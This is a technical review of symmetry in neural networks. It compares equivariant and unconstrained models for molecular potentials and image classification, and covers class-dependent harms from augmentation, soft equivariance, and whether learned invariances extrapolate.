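In the longer runs, the largest TransIP model had a force error of 14.7, higher than the equivariant networks' errors of 13.0 (small eSEN), 9.0 (GemNet-OC) and 6.8 (medium-sized eSEN). It needed 302 million weights to reach that error, but it processed about 25,000 atoms per second, compared with 15,000 for the small eSEN.

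### Learning curves on smaller datasets

Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, because they could switch the symmetry on and off without changing the rest of the network. Their network predicts three perpendicular axes for each atom, which turn with the molecule, and describes the atom's surroundings relative to those axes. When one atom sends a message to another, the program translates it from the sender's axes to the receiver's, which makes the network exactly equivariant. If the program instead gives all atoms the same randomly chosen axes, the method becomes ordinary augmentation with rotated copies.

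They trained both versions on varying fractions of QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules, and predicted two properties. For both properties, the error fell faster with more data when the symmetry was built in, but with little data augmentation sometimes had the lower error. This reverses the usual expectation that built-in symmetry helps most when data are scarce and that augmentation catches up later. Gerhartz and colleagues note that earlier work found the same pattern with a different architecture and dataset. The pattern also fits the rigid-body experiment, where augmentation did best with little data and many passes.

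One possible reason is that random axes also make a small dataset harder to memorize. The result supports the view that symmetry steepens the learning curve, but it comes from a small dataset and provides no evidence about computation.

Results on photographs look more like the usual expectation. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) trained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with and without built-in symmetry under quarter turns on nine datasets of about 3,300 to 262,000 training images each. They then repeated the comparison with both networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows four of the datasets, from smallest to largest.

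| Dataset | From scratch, ordinary | From scratch, quarter turns built in | After ImageNet, ordinary | After ImageNet, quarter turns built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 56.1% | 71.4% | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| Aircraft models | 29.1% | 57.0% | 86.3% | 82.2% |
| Dishes of food | 69.4% | 79.0% | 85.2% | 84.1% |
| Tissue samples | 83.2% | 85.0% | 90.4% | 90.0% |

When trained from scratch, the symmetric network beat the ordinary one on all nine datasets, by 10.3 points on average. The gain shrank by about 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in the number of images, which puts the break-even point at roughly 267,000 images. After training on ImageNet, the ordinary network was ahead by 2.8 points on average. ImageNet training helped the ordinary network most on the datasets where the symmetry had helped most from scratch, so the symmetry and ImageNet training seem to supply some of the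 same knowledge.

The trend comes from comparing nine different tasks, and nobody varied the amount of data within any one of them. The largest dataset, the tissue samples, also has only two classes, and accuracy on it was already high, which left little room for a gain. When Hölzl and colleagues repeated the experiment with two transformer-based networks, the symmetric one was again better on all nine datasets, but the link between the gain and dataset size was weaker and not statistically significant.

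Limited capacity may also help explain the reversal after ImageNet training. The symmetric network shares weights across orientations, so it has only about 8 million, compared with 50 million in the ordinary one. ImageNet has over a million images, and the symmetric network may be too small to learn all it could from them. A test with a much smaller pair of networks supports this explanation, since the gain from the symmetry was 4.8 points there, compared with 11.8 for the full-sized pair. A fair test at scale would enlarge the symmetric network until both networks used the same amount of computation.

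The gain also had little to do with invariance. The symmetric network's final classifier could still use the image's orientation, and a quarter turn left only 69% of the network's predictions unchanged, compared with 66% for the ordinary network. Forcing the output to be invariant lowered accuracy by five points. The benefit when training from scratch probably came from sharing weights across orientations.

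### Where the leading potentials stand

Large interatomic potentials offer a rough check on the exponents that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured, 0.14 for the unconstrained network and 0.40 for eSEN. If these held for bigger networks, the unconstrained network's error would be more than four times eSEN's beyond 10^17 FLOPs, and the ratio would grow by a factor of 1.8 with each tenfold increase in computation. The transformer that Kreiman and colleagues trained has 12 times as many weights as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's largest unconstrained network, yet its force error was only 41% higher than that of an eSEN model after similar computation, and its energy error was lower.

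The most likely explanation is that the simple message-passing network in the scaling study was a weak representative of unconstrained networks. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh report that they couldn't train a plain transformer because its error stopped falling early. Others have since trained one, so the exponent of 0.14 probably describes one design rather than unconstrained networks in general.

Results from 2026 strengthen this reading. *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (2026) introduced AllScAIP, a potential that lets every atom attend to every other and learns rotation symmetry from data. In March it had the best accuracy on OMol25 for both energies and forces, and it was competitive on materials and catalysts. Simulations with it stayed stable for long periods and reproduced measured densities and heats of vaporization. Its developers conclude that rotation symmetry, higher-order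 directional features and even long-range interactions can largely be learned, given enough data and weights.

For OMol25, enough data meant over 101 million quantum calculations, which took at least six billion processor-hours, or about 60 hours per label. Few fields can produce labels on that scale. A model whose error falls faster as data is added could still be very useful to a laboratory with 10,000 measurements, even if unconstrained networks perform best on the largest benchmarks.

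After Bigi and colleagues scaled up the unconstrained network PET for energies and forces, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, used it to predict other properties, such as the electrical response of molecules and the distribution of their electrons. PET matched or beat published reference models and made predictions faster. On the infrared and Raman spectra of 7,184 molecules, versions of PET with at least 11 million weights had smaller errors on individual vibrations than the equivariant model MACE-MDP.

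Some of these properties reveal a drawback of exact symmetry that doesn't appear with energies and forces. An energy is a single number and a force is a vector, but other quantities need features of order 4 or 6, and equivariant layers need steeply more compute as the order rises. Designers therefore keep only low-order features and build the higher ones by multiplying them. Abbott and colleagues tested this shortcut on slightly distorted gold crystals, with a target that contains orders up to 6. Versions of MACE that relied on it could fit the higher orders in training, but on new crystals their predictions for those orders were often no better than always predicting zero. PET networks of the same size learned nearly every order. Versions of MACE that included all the orders directly also worked, but they were slower than PET.

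More weights improved both PET's accuracy and its symmetry. For the most directional part of the electron distribution, though, the symmetry didn't improve much faster than everything else. Between the smallest and largest versions, the error from asymmetry fell by a factor of three to four, but the rest of the error fell almost as much. Even with 65 million weights, the asymmetry error was still at least half as large as the rest.

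Asymmetry was less of a problem for the spectra. The molecules that PET predicted badly were also the ones whose predictions changed most with orientation, but averaging over 24 orientations clearly improved only one of them. Abbott and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to kinds of molecule that are rare in the training data. The scaling study's result with 32 rotations also suggests that asymmetry is often a sign of poor learning rather than its cause.

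A scaling exponent can't be inferred from a top benchmark rank, because developers differ in their budgets, their training methods and how much they tune their models. The 2026 results show that an unconstrained potential can compete at the largest scale currently available, but not whether an equivariant potential with the same budget and tuning would do better.

### An experiment that could settle it

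The two scaling studies differ in both task and architecture, so a natural next step is to train the standard and equivariant transformers on the 34 million molecules, and the message-passing networks on the colliding objects. If the exponents varied with the architecture, the higher-order features of eSEN would be the likely cause of the steep curve. If they varied with the task, symmetry would matter unusually much for molecules.

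To isolate the effect of the symmetry, the experimenters would need a network in which they can turn it off without changing anything else, as Gerhartz and colleagues did with their axes. They would have to tune both versions at several sizes, not only at a million weights, and include a strong unconstrained network such as PET or AllScAIP. They should also report training time next to FLOPs, after a serious effort to make the symmetric version fast. For example, the symmetric ConvNeXt at first classified images at less than half the speed of the ordinary one, although it needed 37% fewer operations. After Hölzl and colleagues rearranged its computations and tuned the compiler, the two ran equally fast.

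The budgets don't need to be enormous. If the exponents differ by 0.26, as they do between eSEN and the unconstrained molecular network, the ratio between the errors changes sixfold over three orders of magnitude of computation, which would be hard to miss. If they differ by only 0.03, the ratio changes by about 23% over the same range, and differences between training runs could hide that. But a change that small would rarely decide which architecture to choose. The constant factor and the speed of the layers would matter more than the exponent.

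## What does a wrong or partly true symmetry cost?

The experiments on scaling used symmetries that follow from the laws of physics. Most symmetries that designers impose on photographs or handwriting have exceptions, and the harm depends on the kind of exception. Turning a 6 upside down changes its label. Cropping a photograph to a tenth of its area leaves some classes of object recognizable but not others. Laying a chair on its side doesn't change its label, but a classifier trained on upright furniture can use orientation as a clue, which it loses if the designer makes it ignore orientation.

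### When the label changes

If an augmentation changes an input's correct label but training keeps the old one, neither more data nor a larger network removes the resulting error. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) prove this for squared error in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*. For example, if training turns a 6 into something people would read as a 9 but keeps the label 6, a network that fits every altered copy perfectly has learned the wrong answer. An exactly invariant architecture has the same problem.

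Adly measured the effect of a wrong symmetry in the experiment with points in a ring, labelled in a pattern of identical petals. One network averages over the correct rotations, and a control averages over the same number of rotations, each 0.7 times the correct size. With eight petals, the correct step is 45 degrees and the control's is 31.5, which moves a point from the middle of a petal into a gap. The control therefore averages over points with different labels. The table shows how many training points each network needed to reach 80% accuracy in at least three of five runs.

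| Petals | Correct rotations | No constraint | Wrong rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | not reached with 6,400 |

With three to eight petals, the network with the wrong rotations needed at least four times as many points as the network with no constraint. With twelve petals, even 6,400 points, the most tested, were not enough for it, though they were enough for the unconstrained network. The statistical support for this is weaker than it looks, because the confidence interval that Adly cites as excluding zero compares the wrong rotations with the correct ones. The interval for the comparison with the unconstrained network, −1.93 to 1.48, includes zero. However, that interval describes how the penalty changes as petals are added, so a constant penalty would also give a value of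 zero.

The study is exploratory, with a tiny network, five runs per setting and sample sizes that double at each step. The control's eight turns of 31.5 degrees don't return a point to where it started, so they don't form a symmetry group and the network isn't exactly invariant to them. In another test, Adly replaced up to 30% of the training labels with ones that broke the symmetry, and the advantage of the correct rotations hardly changed. But the test labels still followed the symmetry exactly, so this doesn't show what happens when the symmetry is only partly true.

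### When the label survives in some classes only

Random cropping, the most common augmentation for photographs, cuts out a random part of each picture and enlarges it to full size. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet while lowering the smallest permitted crop from 100% of the picture to 8%, and averaged the results of 20 networks per setting. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%.

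Some classes need more of the picture than others. When Balestriero and colleagues showed crops to trained networks, the networks could recognize certain classes from 8% of the picture, while other classes became harder to recognize at about 50%. The harm also carried over to a new task. When the researchers reused the ImageNet networks to classify plants and animals, training only a final layer, the crops in the earlier training lowered accuracy on one of the 10,000 classes from 70% to 30%.

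Weight decay, which penalizes large weights and involves no transformation, also helped some classes at the expense of others, so not all of this harm comes from a wrong invariance. With a ResNet-50, a statistical test showed no significant accuracy gain from crops in 4.5% of the classes and none from weight decay in 30%. With ConvNeXt, a newer network, the figures were 0.1% and 79%. Any setting tuned for average accuracy can be wrong for individual classes. If one could choose the best crop size for each class and combine the results, average accuracy would be 79.4% instead of 77.1%.

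Scoring with better labels removes much of the remaining harm. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many show several objects, and some classes are nearly synonyms, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) rescored the networks with labels that accept any correct description, in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*. For the 50 classes that strong cropping had hurt most, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 points to 1. No class lost more than 11 points. With the new labels, the barn spider class, the standard example of harm, had its highest accuracy under the strongest cropping.

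Cropping can still cause real mistakes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions in the most affected classes by type. About 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. Another 16% were between near-synonyms. The remaining 10% were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

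This explains why the classes that cropping hurt did not recover when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping them. In the example, crops of cars harm "wheel", so the cars need milder cropping. Kirichenko and colleagues identified the classes that gained the most false positives as crops got smaller, and used milder cropping on those. The table shows accuracy on the original ImageNet labels.

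| Cropping policy | All 1,000 classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the affected classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The last policy recovered nearly half of what the affected classes lose under strong cropping, and lowered the overall average by only 0.1 points. Removing crops from the affected classes made the results for those classes much worse, probably because nearly all the close-ups in training then had other labels. The successful policy takes more computation, because it requires training networks at several cropping strengths to find out which classes images are wrongly assigned to.

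Mahan and colleagues extended Augerino, which learns one range of rotations for augmenting the whole dataset during training, to learn a separate range for each class. At prediction time the class is unknown, so the network guesses it from the unaltered picture and then averages its predictions over rotations in that class's range. On a dataset where 6s and 9s were near upright and the other digits appeared at all angles, Augerino learned a shared range of about 120 degrees either way, which is too wide for a 6. The version with separate ranges kept 6s and 9s to about 45 degrees and reached 97.5% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for Augerino.

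Learning a separate range for each class lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 72.5% on ten classes of natural photographs from CIFAR-100. The learned ranges were still mostly sensible. The method learned little rotation for clocks, many of which were clock towers, and it recognized crabs better than Augerino did at every angle. Each range is learned from the examples of one class, which are probably too few. A similar method for brightness also lowered accuracy, from 77.3% to 73.4%, even though the experimenters had varied the brightness of only some classes.

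*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (Jiang, Ban and Weng, 2024) keeps the augmentation unchanged and adjusts how much each class counts in training. It describes training as a game in which one player gives more weight to classes with low accuracy and the other trains the network to maximize the weighted accuracy. Without a minimum weight for every class, the first player gave all the weight to the class with the lowest accuracy. That class changed from round to round, and training never settled. With a minimum, accuracy was more even across classes on six datasets, and average accuracy fell little. The paper also concludes that augmentation is only one cause of differences in accuracy between classes.

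Blending pictures, like cropping them, can harm some classes, as *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) shows. Augmentation can also harm rare classes. In *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026), a classifier of animal breeds was 12.8 points less accurate on rare breeds than on common ones. Ordinary augmentation widened the gap by 15.7%, to about 14.8 points, while adding pictures from a fine-tuned image generator narrowed it to 11.1.

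### When orientation is a clue

Sometimes a symmetry holds for every label in a dataset, but the data come in preferred orientations. Lawrence and colleagues test for this without using the labels. They split a dataset in half, rotate every example in one half at random, and train a small network to tell the two halves apart. If the original data come in all orientations equally often, the network can only score 50% on new examples, the same as guessing. A score near 100% means the data have strongly preferred orientations.

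The highest possible score is lower for small groups. Suppose every digit is upright and the program turns half of them by a random multiple of 90 degrees. A quarter of the turned digits end up upright, so no network can tell that they were turned. The best possible score is therefore 1 − ½ × ¼ = 87.5%, and the network scored 86.9% on MNIST.

Standard scientific datasets were far from symmetric. On the small molecules of QM9, the network scored 98.3%, because the software that produced the molecular shapes probably aligns them by default. Lawrence and colleagues also tested text files that list the atoms of a crystal. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the list made a language model worse at generating crystals, although the order has no physical meaning. A classifier distinguished shuffled lists from the originals 95% of the time, so the order follows conventions that a language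 model can use.

Augmentation had mixed results on these datasets, although one would expect it to hurt on all of them. The table compares networks trained with and without random rotations and tested on the original orientations. It also includes networks with the symmetry built in. The first two rows show accuracy and the others show errors, each in the usual unit for its property. ModelNet40 is a set of about 12,000 computer models of objects such as chairs and aeroplanes, in 40 classes.

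| Task | Score for spotting rotated copies | Trained without rotations | Trained with rotations | Symmetry built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, accuracy | 93.9% | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| MNIST, accuracy | 86.9% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| QM9, strength of the dipole | 98.3% | 275 | 245 | 131 |
| QM9, energy gap | 98.3% | 181 | 172 | 151 |
| QM9, heat capacity | 98.3% | 143 | 146 | 110 |
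| QM7b molecules, dipole as an arrow | 89.7% | 100 | 52 | 41 |

Rotations lowered the score on ModelNet40 by 16 points, but they improved predictions of most molecular properties and did little harm to the rest. The amount of asymmetry doesn't explain this difference, because the molecule dataset, QM9, is the least symmetric of the four. It matters more whether orientation helps predict the answer. A molecule's energy gap doesn't depend on how a program placed the molecule, but objects in ModelNet40 stand in orientations typical of their class, so orientation helps to identify them.

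Lawrence and colleagues therefore propose a second measure. An untrained network with built-in rotation symmetry assigns an orientation to each example, and a second network predicts the label from this orientation alone. They repeat the test on randomly rotated examples, whose orientations carry no information, and compare the two results. On ModelNet40, accuracy was 12.5% with the original orientations and 8.9% after random rotation, a ratio of 1.41. For the QM9 properties, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05. When they aligned each QM7b molecule so that its dipole pointed along the same axis, the ratio was 3.5, and an ordinary network trained without rotations beat one with the symmetry built in.

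The measure ranks these cases correctly, but there are few of them, and Lawrence and colleagues haven't established how large a ratio should worry a designer. The gap between 12.5% and 8.9% also looks small next to a loss of 16 points. An untrained network may assign orientations crudely and so understate how much they reveal. On ModelNet40, the network with built-in symmetry did about as badly as the augmented one. This suggests that the damage came mostly from losing the clue, and less from any difficulty in learning the symmetry from rotated copies.

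The measure explains why the symmetry does no harm on QM9, but not why it helps. Lawrence and colleagues hypothesise that it helps because small parts of a molecule come in many more orientations than whole molecules do. When they cut molecules into neighbourhoods of bonded atoms and repeated the first test, the score fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. Symmetric networks for molecules usually work on such neighbourhoods, so they can reuse what they learn about a group of atoms wherever it occurs. But small patches of the ModelNet40 objects were also less aligned, with a score of 55.6% for patches of ten points.

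They advise using the symmetry if the data are already close to symmetric, if the orientation doesn't predict the label, or if the model must also work on unusual orientations. The symmetry is a doubtful choice only when none of these holds. The last condition matters a great deal for ModelNet40, where the network that scored 78.1% without rotations in training scored 16.9% when the test objects were rotated.

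### How augmentation can hurt when the true function is invariant

Lawrence and colleagues also analysed linear regression on data with preferred orientations. When there are fewer features than examples, training on all the transformed copies always reduces the expected error, even if the data aren't symmetric. This matches the favourable case of the manager with fifty thermometers. When there are more features than examples, which is closer to the case of a large neural network, augmentation can increase the error.

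Suppose the building has 200 rooms with five thermometers each, giving 1,000 readings a day, and the manager has 100 days of data. The heating bill depends only on the room totals. But when the sun warms a room, the thermometer by the window rises most, so the total and the differences between the thermometers change together. Suppose also that ten such patterns account for nearly all the variation in the readings. Because there are more readings per day than days of data, the manager can find weights on the readings that match every past bill exactly, including its noise, and uses the smallest such weights.

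In the simplified model that Lawrence and colleagues study, the expected error for this building is about 0.22 without augmentation and 1.11 with it, if the noise in the bills has a variance of 1. Both fits absorb this noise, partly in the ten strong patterns and partly in the remaining directions in which the readings can vary. The ordinary fit has 990 remaining directions, but the augmented fit has only 190, because augmentation removes every direction that isn't invariant. Noise spread over fewer directions causes larger errors on new days.

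Lawrence and colleagues call the discarded features proxies, since a difference between thermometers carries information about the room total even though the bill doesn't depend on that difference. In their model, discarding these features hurts only when correlations are strong and there are few strong patterns compared with the number of features. The analysis also sets the penalty on large weights to zero, and a well-chosen penalty would probably reduce the harm. Nobody has shown that this happened to the networks on ModelNet40.

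Averaging the weights after an ordinary fit is riskier than augmentation on such data. If a room total and a difference between thermometers nearly always move together, an ordinary fit can give them large weights of opposite sign whose effects almost cancel. Averaging within the room removes the weight on the difference and leaves the weight on the total uncancelled, so the error can be far larger than if the manager had ignored the symmetry.

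### Models that ignore too much

A model can also ignore changes that matter even if nobody designed it to. Researchers who work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, mostly study tiny, irrelevant changes that alter the output. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that the same networks are also too invariant, so a large, relevant change can leave the output the same.

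Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards. For each image it computes as many numbers as there are pixels, uses 1,000 of them to score the ImageNet classes, and ignores the rest. They combined the 1,000 scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, and ran the network backwards to get a new picture. It looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. They could give almost any picture almost any classification this way. The classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18, and a similar attack worked on a ResNet-152, which can't run backwards.

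They attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. It rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the class, but not for finding more. A network that can identify every training dog by its fur needn't learn anything about a dog's shape. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the disregarded numbers, while the main network learns to leave no information about the label in them. They prove that this removes the problem, but only under assumptions about how the altered images differ from the training images.

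Designers make the problem worse when they deliberately build in an invariance that turns out to be wrong. A common defence against adversarial examples trains the network to keep its answer when each pixel changes by no more than a fixed amount. This invariance is specified by hand, and some of the changes it permits alter the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5.

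To find such changes automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a digit, searched for the training digit with a different label that matched it most closely after small shifts and rotations, and copied over parts of the difference. They also altered some digits by hand, and asked people to label the results. They then tested a network that is mathematically guaranteed to give the original label for 87% of the MNIST test digits, even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Because of this guarantee, the network often kept the original label when people saw a different digit. On digits altered within that limit, it agreed with people on 60% of those changed by the program and 12% of those changed by hand.

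Networks with stronger defences disagreed with people more often. Even those trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 were more vulnerable to this attack than undefended ones. Choosing a smaller limit leaves the network sensitive to harmless changes, because pixel distance doesn't match what people see. Moving a digit sideways changes many pixels but not the label, while closing a small gap in its outline can change the label by altering only a few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always puts pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task. They suggest that data augmentation may reduce both kinds of error, since a designer can choose alterations by how they affect a picture's meaning.

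### Enforcing a symmetry only partly

Many researchers respond to imperfect symmetries with soft constraints, the kind of preference that Wilson favours. The simplest definition of a soft symmetry puts a limit δ on how far the output for a transformed input may differ from the transformed output:

‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ ≤ δ

*Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) points out that this limit depends on the scale of the output. Changing the unit of energy from electronvolts to thousandths of an electronvolt makes the difference a thousand times larger, although the model is no less symmetric. The paper's definition divides the difference by the size of the input and by how steeply the output changes around that input, so the limit doesn't depend on the units.

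Designers can relax a network's symmetry in several ways. Some add an unconstrained path alongside the symmetric layers and penalize its weights, so that training uses it only when the data justify it. One flaw in this design, noted in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026), is that the free path can also represent symmetric functions, so the model can express the same function in two ways. Other designers let the shared weights differ slightly, so that the template for a vertical edge need not be an exact copy of the one for a horizontal edge. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) adds a non-symmetric term to each layer and learns from the data how strongly to apply it. Data augmentation is the most common way to get approximate symmetry in practice, according to Santos-Escriche and colleagues.

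In the earlier example of face brightness, mirroring every photograph treats the two halves as equal, although their true brightness differs by 0.2. A soft version measures the difference between the halves and keeps only part of it. The table gives the expected squared error for each half when the program keeps the best share of that difference.

| Photographs | No mirroring | Full mirroring | Soft version | Share of the difference kept |
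|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.058 | 17% |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 50% |
| 500 | 0.0020 | 0.0110 | 0.0019 | 91% |

With the best share, the soft version is never worse than either extreme, and it helps most where the extremes are equally good. But the best share depends on the amount of data and on the true difference, which the designer doesn't know. A designer who kept 17% with 500 photographs would get an error of 0.008, four times the error with no mirroring. The strength of a soft constraint therefore has to be tuned or learned, like that of an augmentation.

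Published results broadly agree with this. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) cites 2022 experiments in which partial symmetry could be preferable to exact symmetry for imperfectly symmetric systems, and a similar finding for control tasks in reinforcement learning. Tahmasebi and Weber cite a 2023 proof that a model can generalize better even when the task's symmetry is only approximate.

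Relaxing the constraint can also help when the symmetry is exactly true, because strictly symmetric networks are sometimes hard to train. Several recent methods loosen the constraint early in training and tighten it later. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) does this with positional encodings, which are extra inputs that encode order or position. The resulting networks matched or beat strictly symmetric ones and were still exactly equivariant when making predictions. This approach doesn't help when the symmetry is wrong, because the finished network still enforces it.

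A network whose symmetry constraint is still soft after training does not guarantee the symmetry, so the designer has to measure how far the network departs from it. Such a network also has more weights to fit than one with built-in symmetry, so it saves less data when the symmetry holds. A single soft constraint for the whole dataset does not solve the problem of classes with different symmetries, unless the model can keep the symmetry for some inputs and depart from it for others.

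## Does a learned invariance hold outside the training data?

A network with a built-in symmetry respects it on every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, while a network that learned the symmetry from examples may respect it only on inputs similar to those examples. The difference hardly matters if the training data cover everything the network will receive, but a digit reader trained only on slightly slanted 5s may misread one that is upside down.

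The guarantee for built-in symmetry takes one line to derive. Suppose a network F predicts how a scene will move, and turning the scene x turns the correct answer y with it. If F is equivariant, its error on the turned scene is

‖F(gx) − gy‖ = ‖gF(x) − gy‖ = ‖F(x) − y‖

because a rotation doesn't change lengths. The error is therefore the same at every orientation, even if all the training scenes had similar ones.

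Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, tested small networks that predict the effect of an action on a scene. The training scenes covered only a limited range of orientations, such as 0 to 90 degrees. The equivariant network's error was the same at all orientations to within 0.2%. A larger unconstrained network had a squared error about 13 times as high at the worst unfamiliar orientation as at the familiar ones in two dimensions, and 17 times as high in three. Training it on scenes rotated through the whole range lowered the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46.

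The equivariant network's error was the same at every orientation, but it was not small. In three dimensions, its squared error was 43% of that from predicting no change at all, and the unconstrained network fitted the orientations seen in training at least as well. A built-in symmetry makes a network equally accurate on every transformed version of an input, but does not raise that accuracy.

### From common classes to rare ones

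Many datasets contain thousands of pictures of some classes and only a handful of others. A network that learns from the common classes that rotating a picture doesn't change its class could, in principle, apply this to the rare ones. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* They took pictures of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes and removed pictures until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had five. In one version of the dataset they rotated each picture once by a random angle. In another they changed the brightness of the background, and in a third they thickened or thinned the strokes.

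After training, they applied the same kind of change to new pictures and measured how much the predicted probabilities moved. In all three versions, the networks were much less invariant on the small classes than on the large ones. Showing the small classes more often late in training reduced the gap but didn't close it, since repeating the same five pictures adds no new angles. The researchers also built datasets in which every class had the same number of original characters, and the large classes differed only in having more transformed copies. The trend was the same, so the gap came mainly from the variety of transformations in each class, not the number of characters.

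Zhou and colleagues then made the transfer explicit by training an image generator on the whole dataset without class labels, so that it would learn the kinds of variation that all classes share. While training the classifier, they used the generator to alter pictures from the small classes. It produced varied backgrounds and stroke widths even for the smallest class. Combined with more frequent sampling of small classes, this improved accuracy on unbalanced sets of traffic signs and small photographs. They did not attempt rotation, because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned it.

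### Digits with one position missing

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, set an easier test, in which the incomplete class lacks only one angle. They made eight copies of every MNIST digit, rotated in 45-degree steps. The training set contained nine of the digit classes at all eight angles, but lacked the upright copies of the tenth, for example the 5s. A network that had learned that orientation doesn't matter for any digit should recognize an upright 5.

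They tried a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class. All three networks did about as well on new digits in familiar positions as on the training digits, but far worse on the missing position. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, and the networks showed no sign of the sudden late improvement seen on some other tasks. Dividing the circle into more angles did help, and with enough angles the networks recognized the missing position too.

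Perin and Deny propose an explanation that treats the networks as kernel methods, which predict a new picture's label from its similarity to the training pictures. The architecture fixes the similarity measure in advance, and nothing in the calculation represents the fact that one picture is a rotation of another. The method therefore learns only where the 3s and 7s lie, even with complete sets of them.

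Take one 5 and one 3, each at N angles, so that each digit's pictures form a ring in the space of images. Label the pictures of the 5 as +1 and those of the 3 as −1, and remove one picture. If the two rings interleave evenly, the prediction for the missing picture has an error of

error = (1/λ_N) / average of (1/λ_k)

The numbers λ_k are the strengths of the waves that make up the similarities around the rings. The fastest wave, with strength λ_N, alternates between plus and minus from one picture to the next, as the labels do. The error is lower when the two digits are far apart, because this wave is then strong and the numerator is small. The error is also lower when neighbouring angles look almost the same, because similarity then changes slowly around the rings, so many of the other waves are very weak and the denominator is large.

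Suppose each ring has a radius of 1 and two points at distance r have similarity exp(−r²). An error above 1 means that the prediction has the wrong sign.

| Distance between the rings | Error with 4 angles | Error with 8 angles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

With four angles and a distance of 1, the pictures closest to the gap belong to the wrong digit, at a squared distance of 1.59 against 2 for the right digit. With eight angles, the right digit is closer, at 0.59 against 1.15. This is because the gap is now narrow enough to fill in from its two sides, not because the method has learned anything about rotation.

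Rings from real digits don't interleave evenly, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to make them fit this pattern. The formula still tracked the kernel method's exact predictions for pairs of digits, and it agreed reasonably well with trained networks of ordinary width. In a test with all ten classes and 13 digits per class, accuracy on the missing position rose gradually with the number of angles, both in the theory and in the trained network, with no jump to suggest that the network had suddenly learned the rule.

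Shifts are a useful check on the theory because convolutional networks have that symmetry partly built in. On digits shifted around the image, a convolutional network that averaged its features over all positions before classifying had no error at the position missing from the training data. A network with a fully connected final layer generalized poorly, although its convolutional layers were equivariant.

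Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture lacks, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Their theory describes networks whose measure of similarity stays fixed during training, whereas real networks can change theirs as they learn features. Perin and Deny accept that such networks might learn symmetries in some cases, and that other datasets or architectures could behave differently. Their trained networks followed the theory on small pictures of digits, but it fitted poorly for the convolutional network with averaging, which did well on rotated digits without built-in rotation symmetry.

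### Transformers that go beyond their training range

The transformers that Santos-Escriche and colleagues studied in 2026 are a counterexample to the broad conclusion. These models classified objects such as chairs and tables, each given as 1,024 points in space. The researchers trained them on objects rotated by less than 90 degrees and tested them on rotations between 90 and 180 degrees. They did the same with shifts (up to 1.5 units in training and 1.5 to 3 in testing, for objects that fit between −1 and 1) and enlargements (up to 1.5 times in training and 1.5 to 2 times in testing).

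The transformers stayed accurate and largely invariant outside the training range. On rotations and reflections they performed nearly as well as PointNet, a network with modules that learn to put each object in a standard pose. DeepSets, a simpler network that processes every point separately and adds up the results, extrapolated badly, and its accuracy was close to chance on large shifts. The transformers also did worst on shifts, both for these objects and for the small molecules in QM9.

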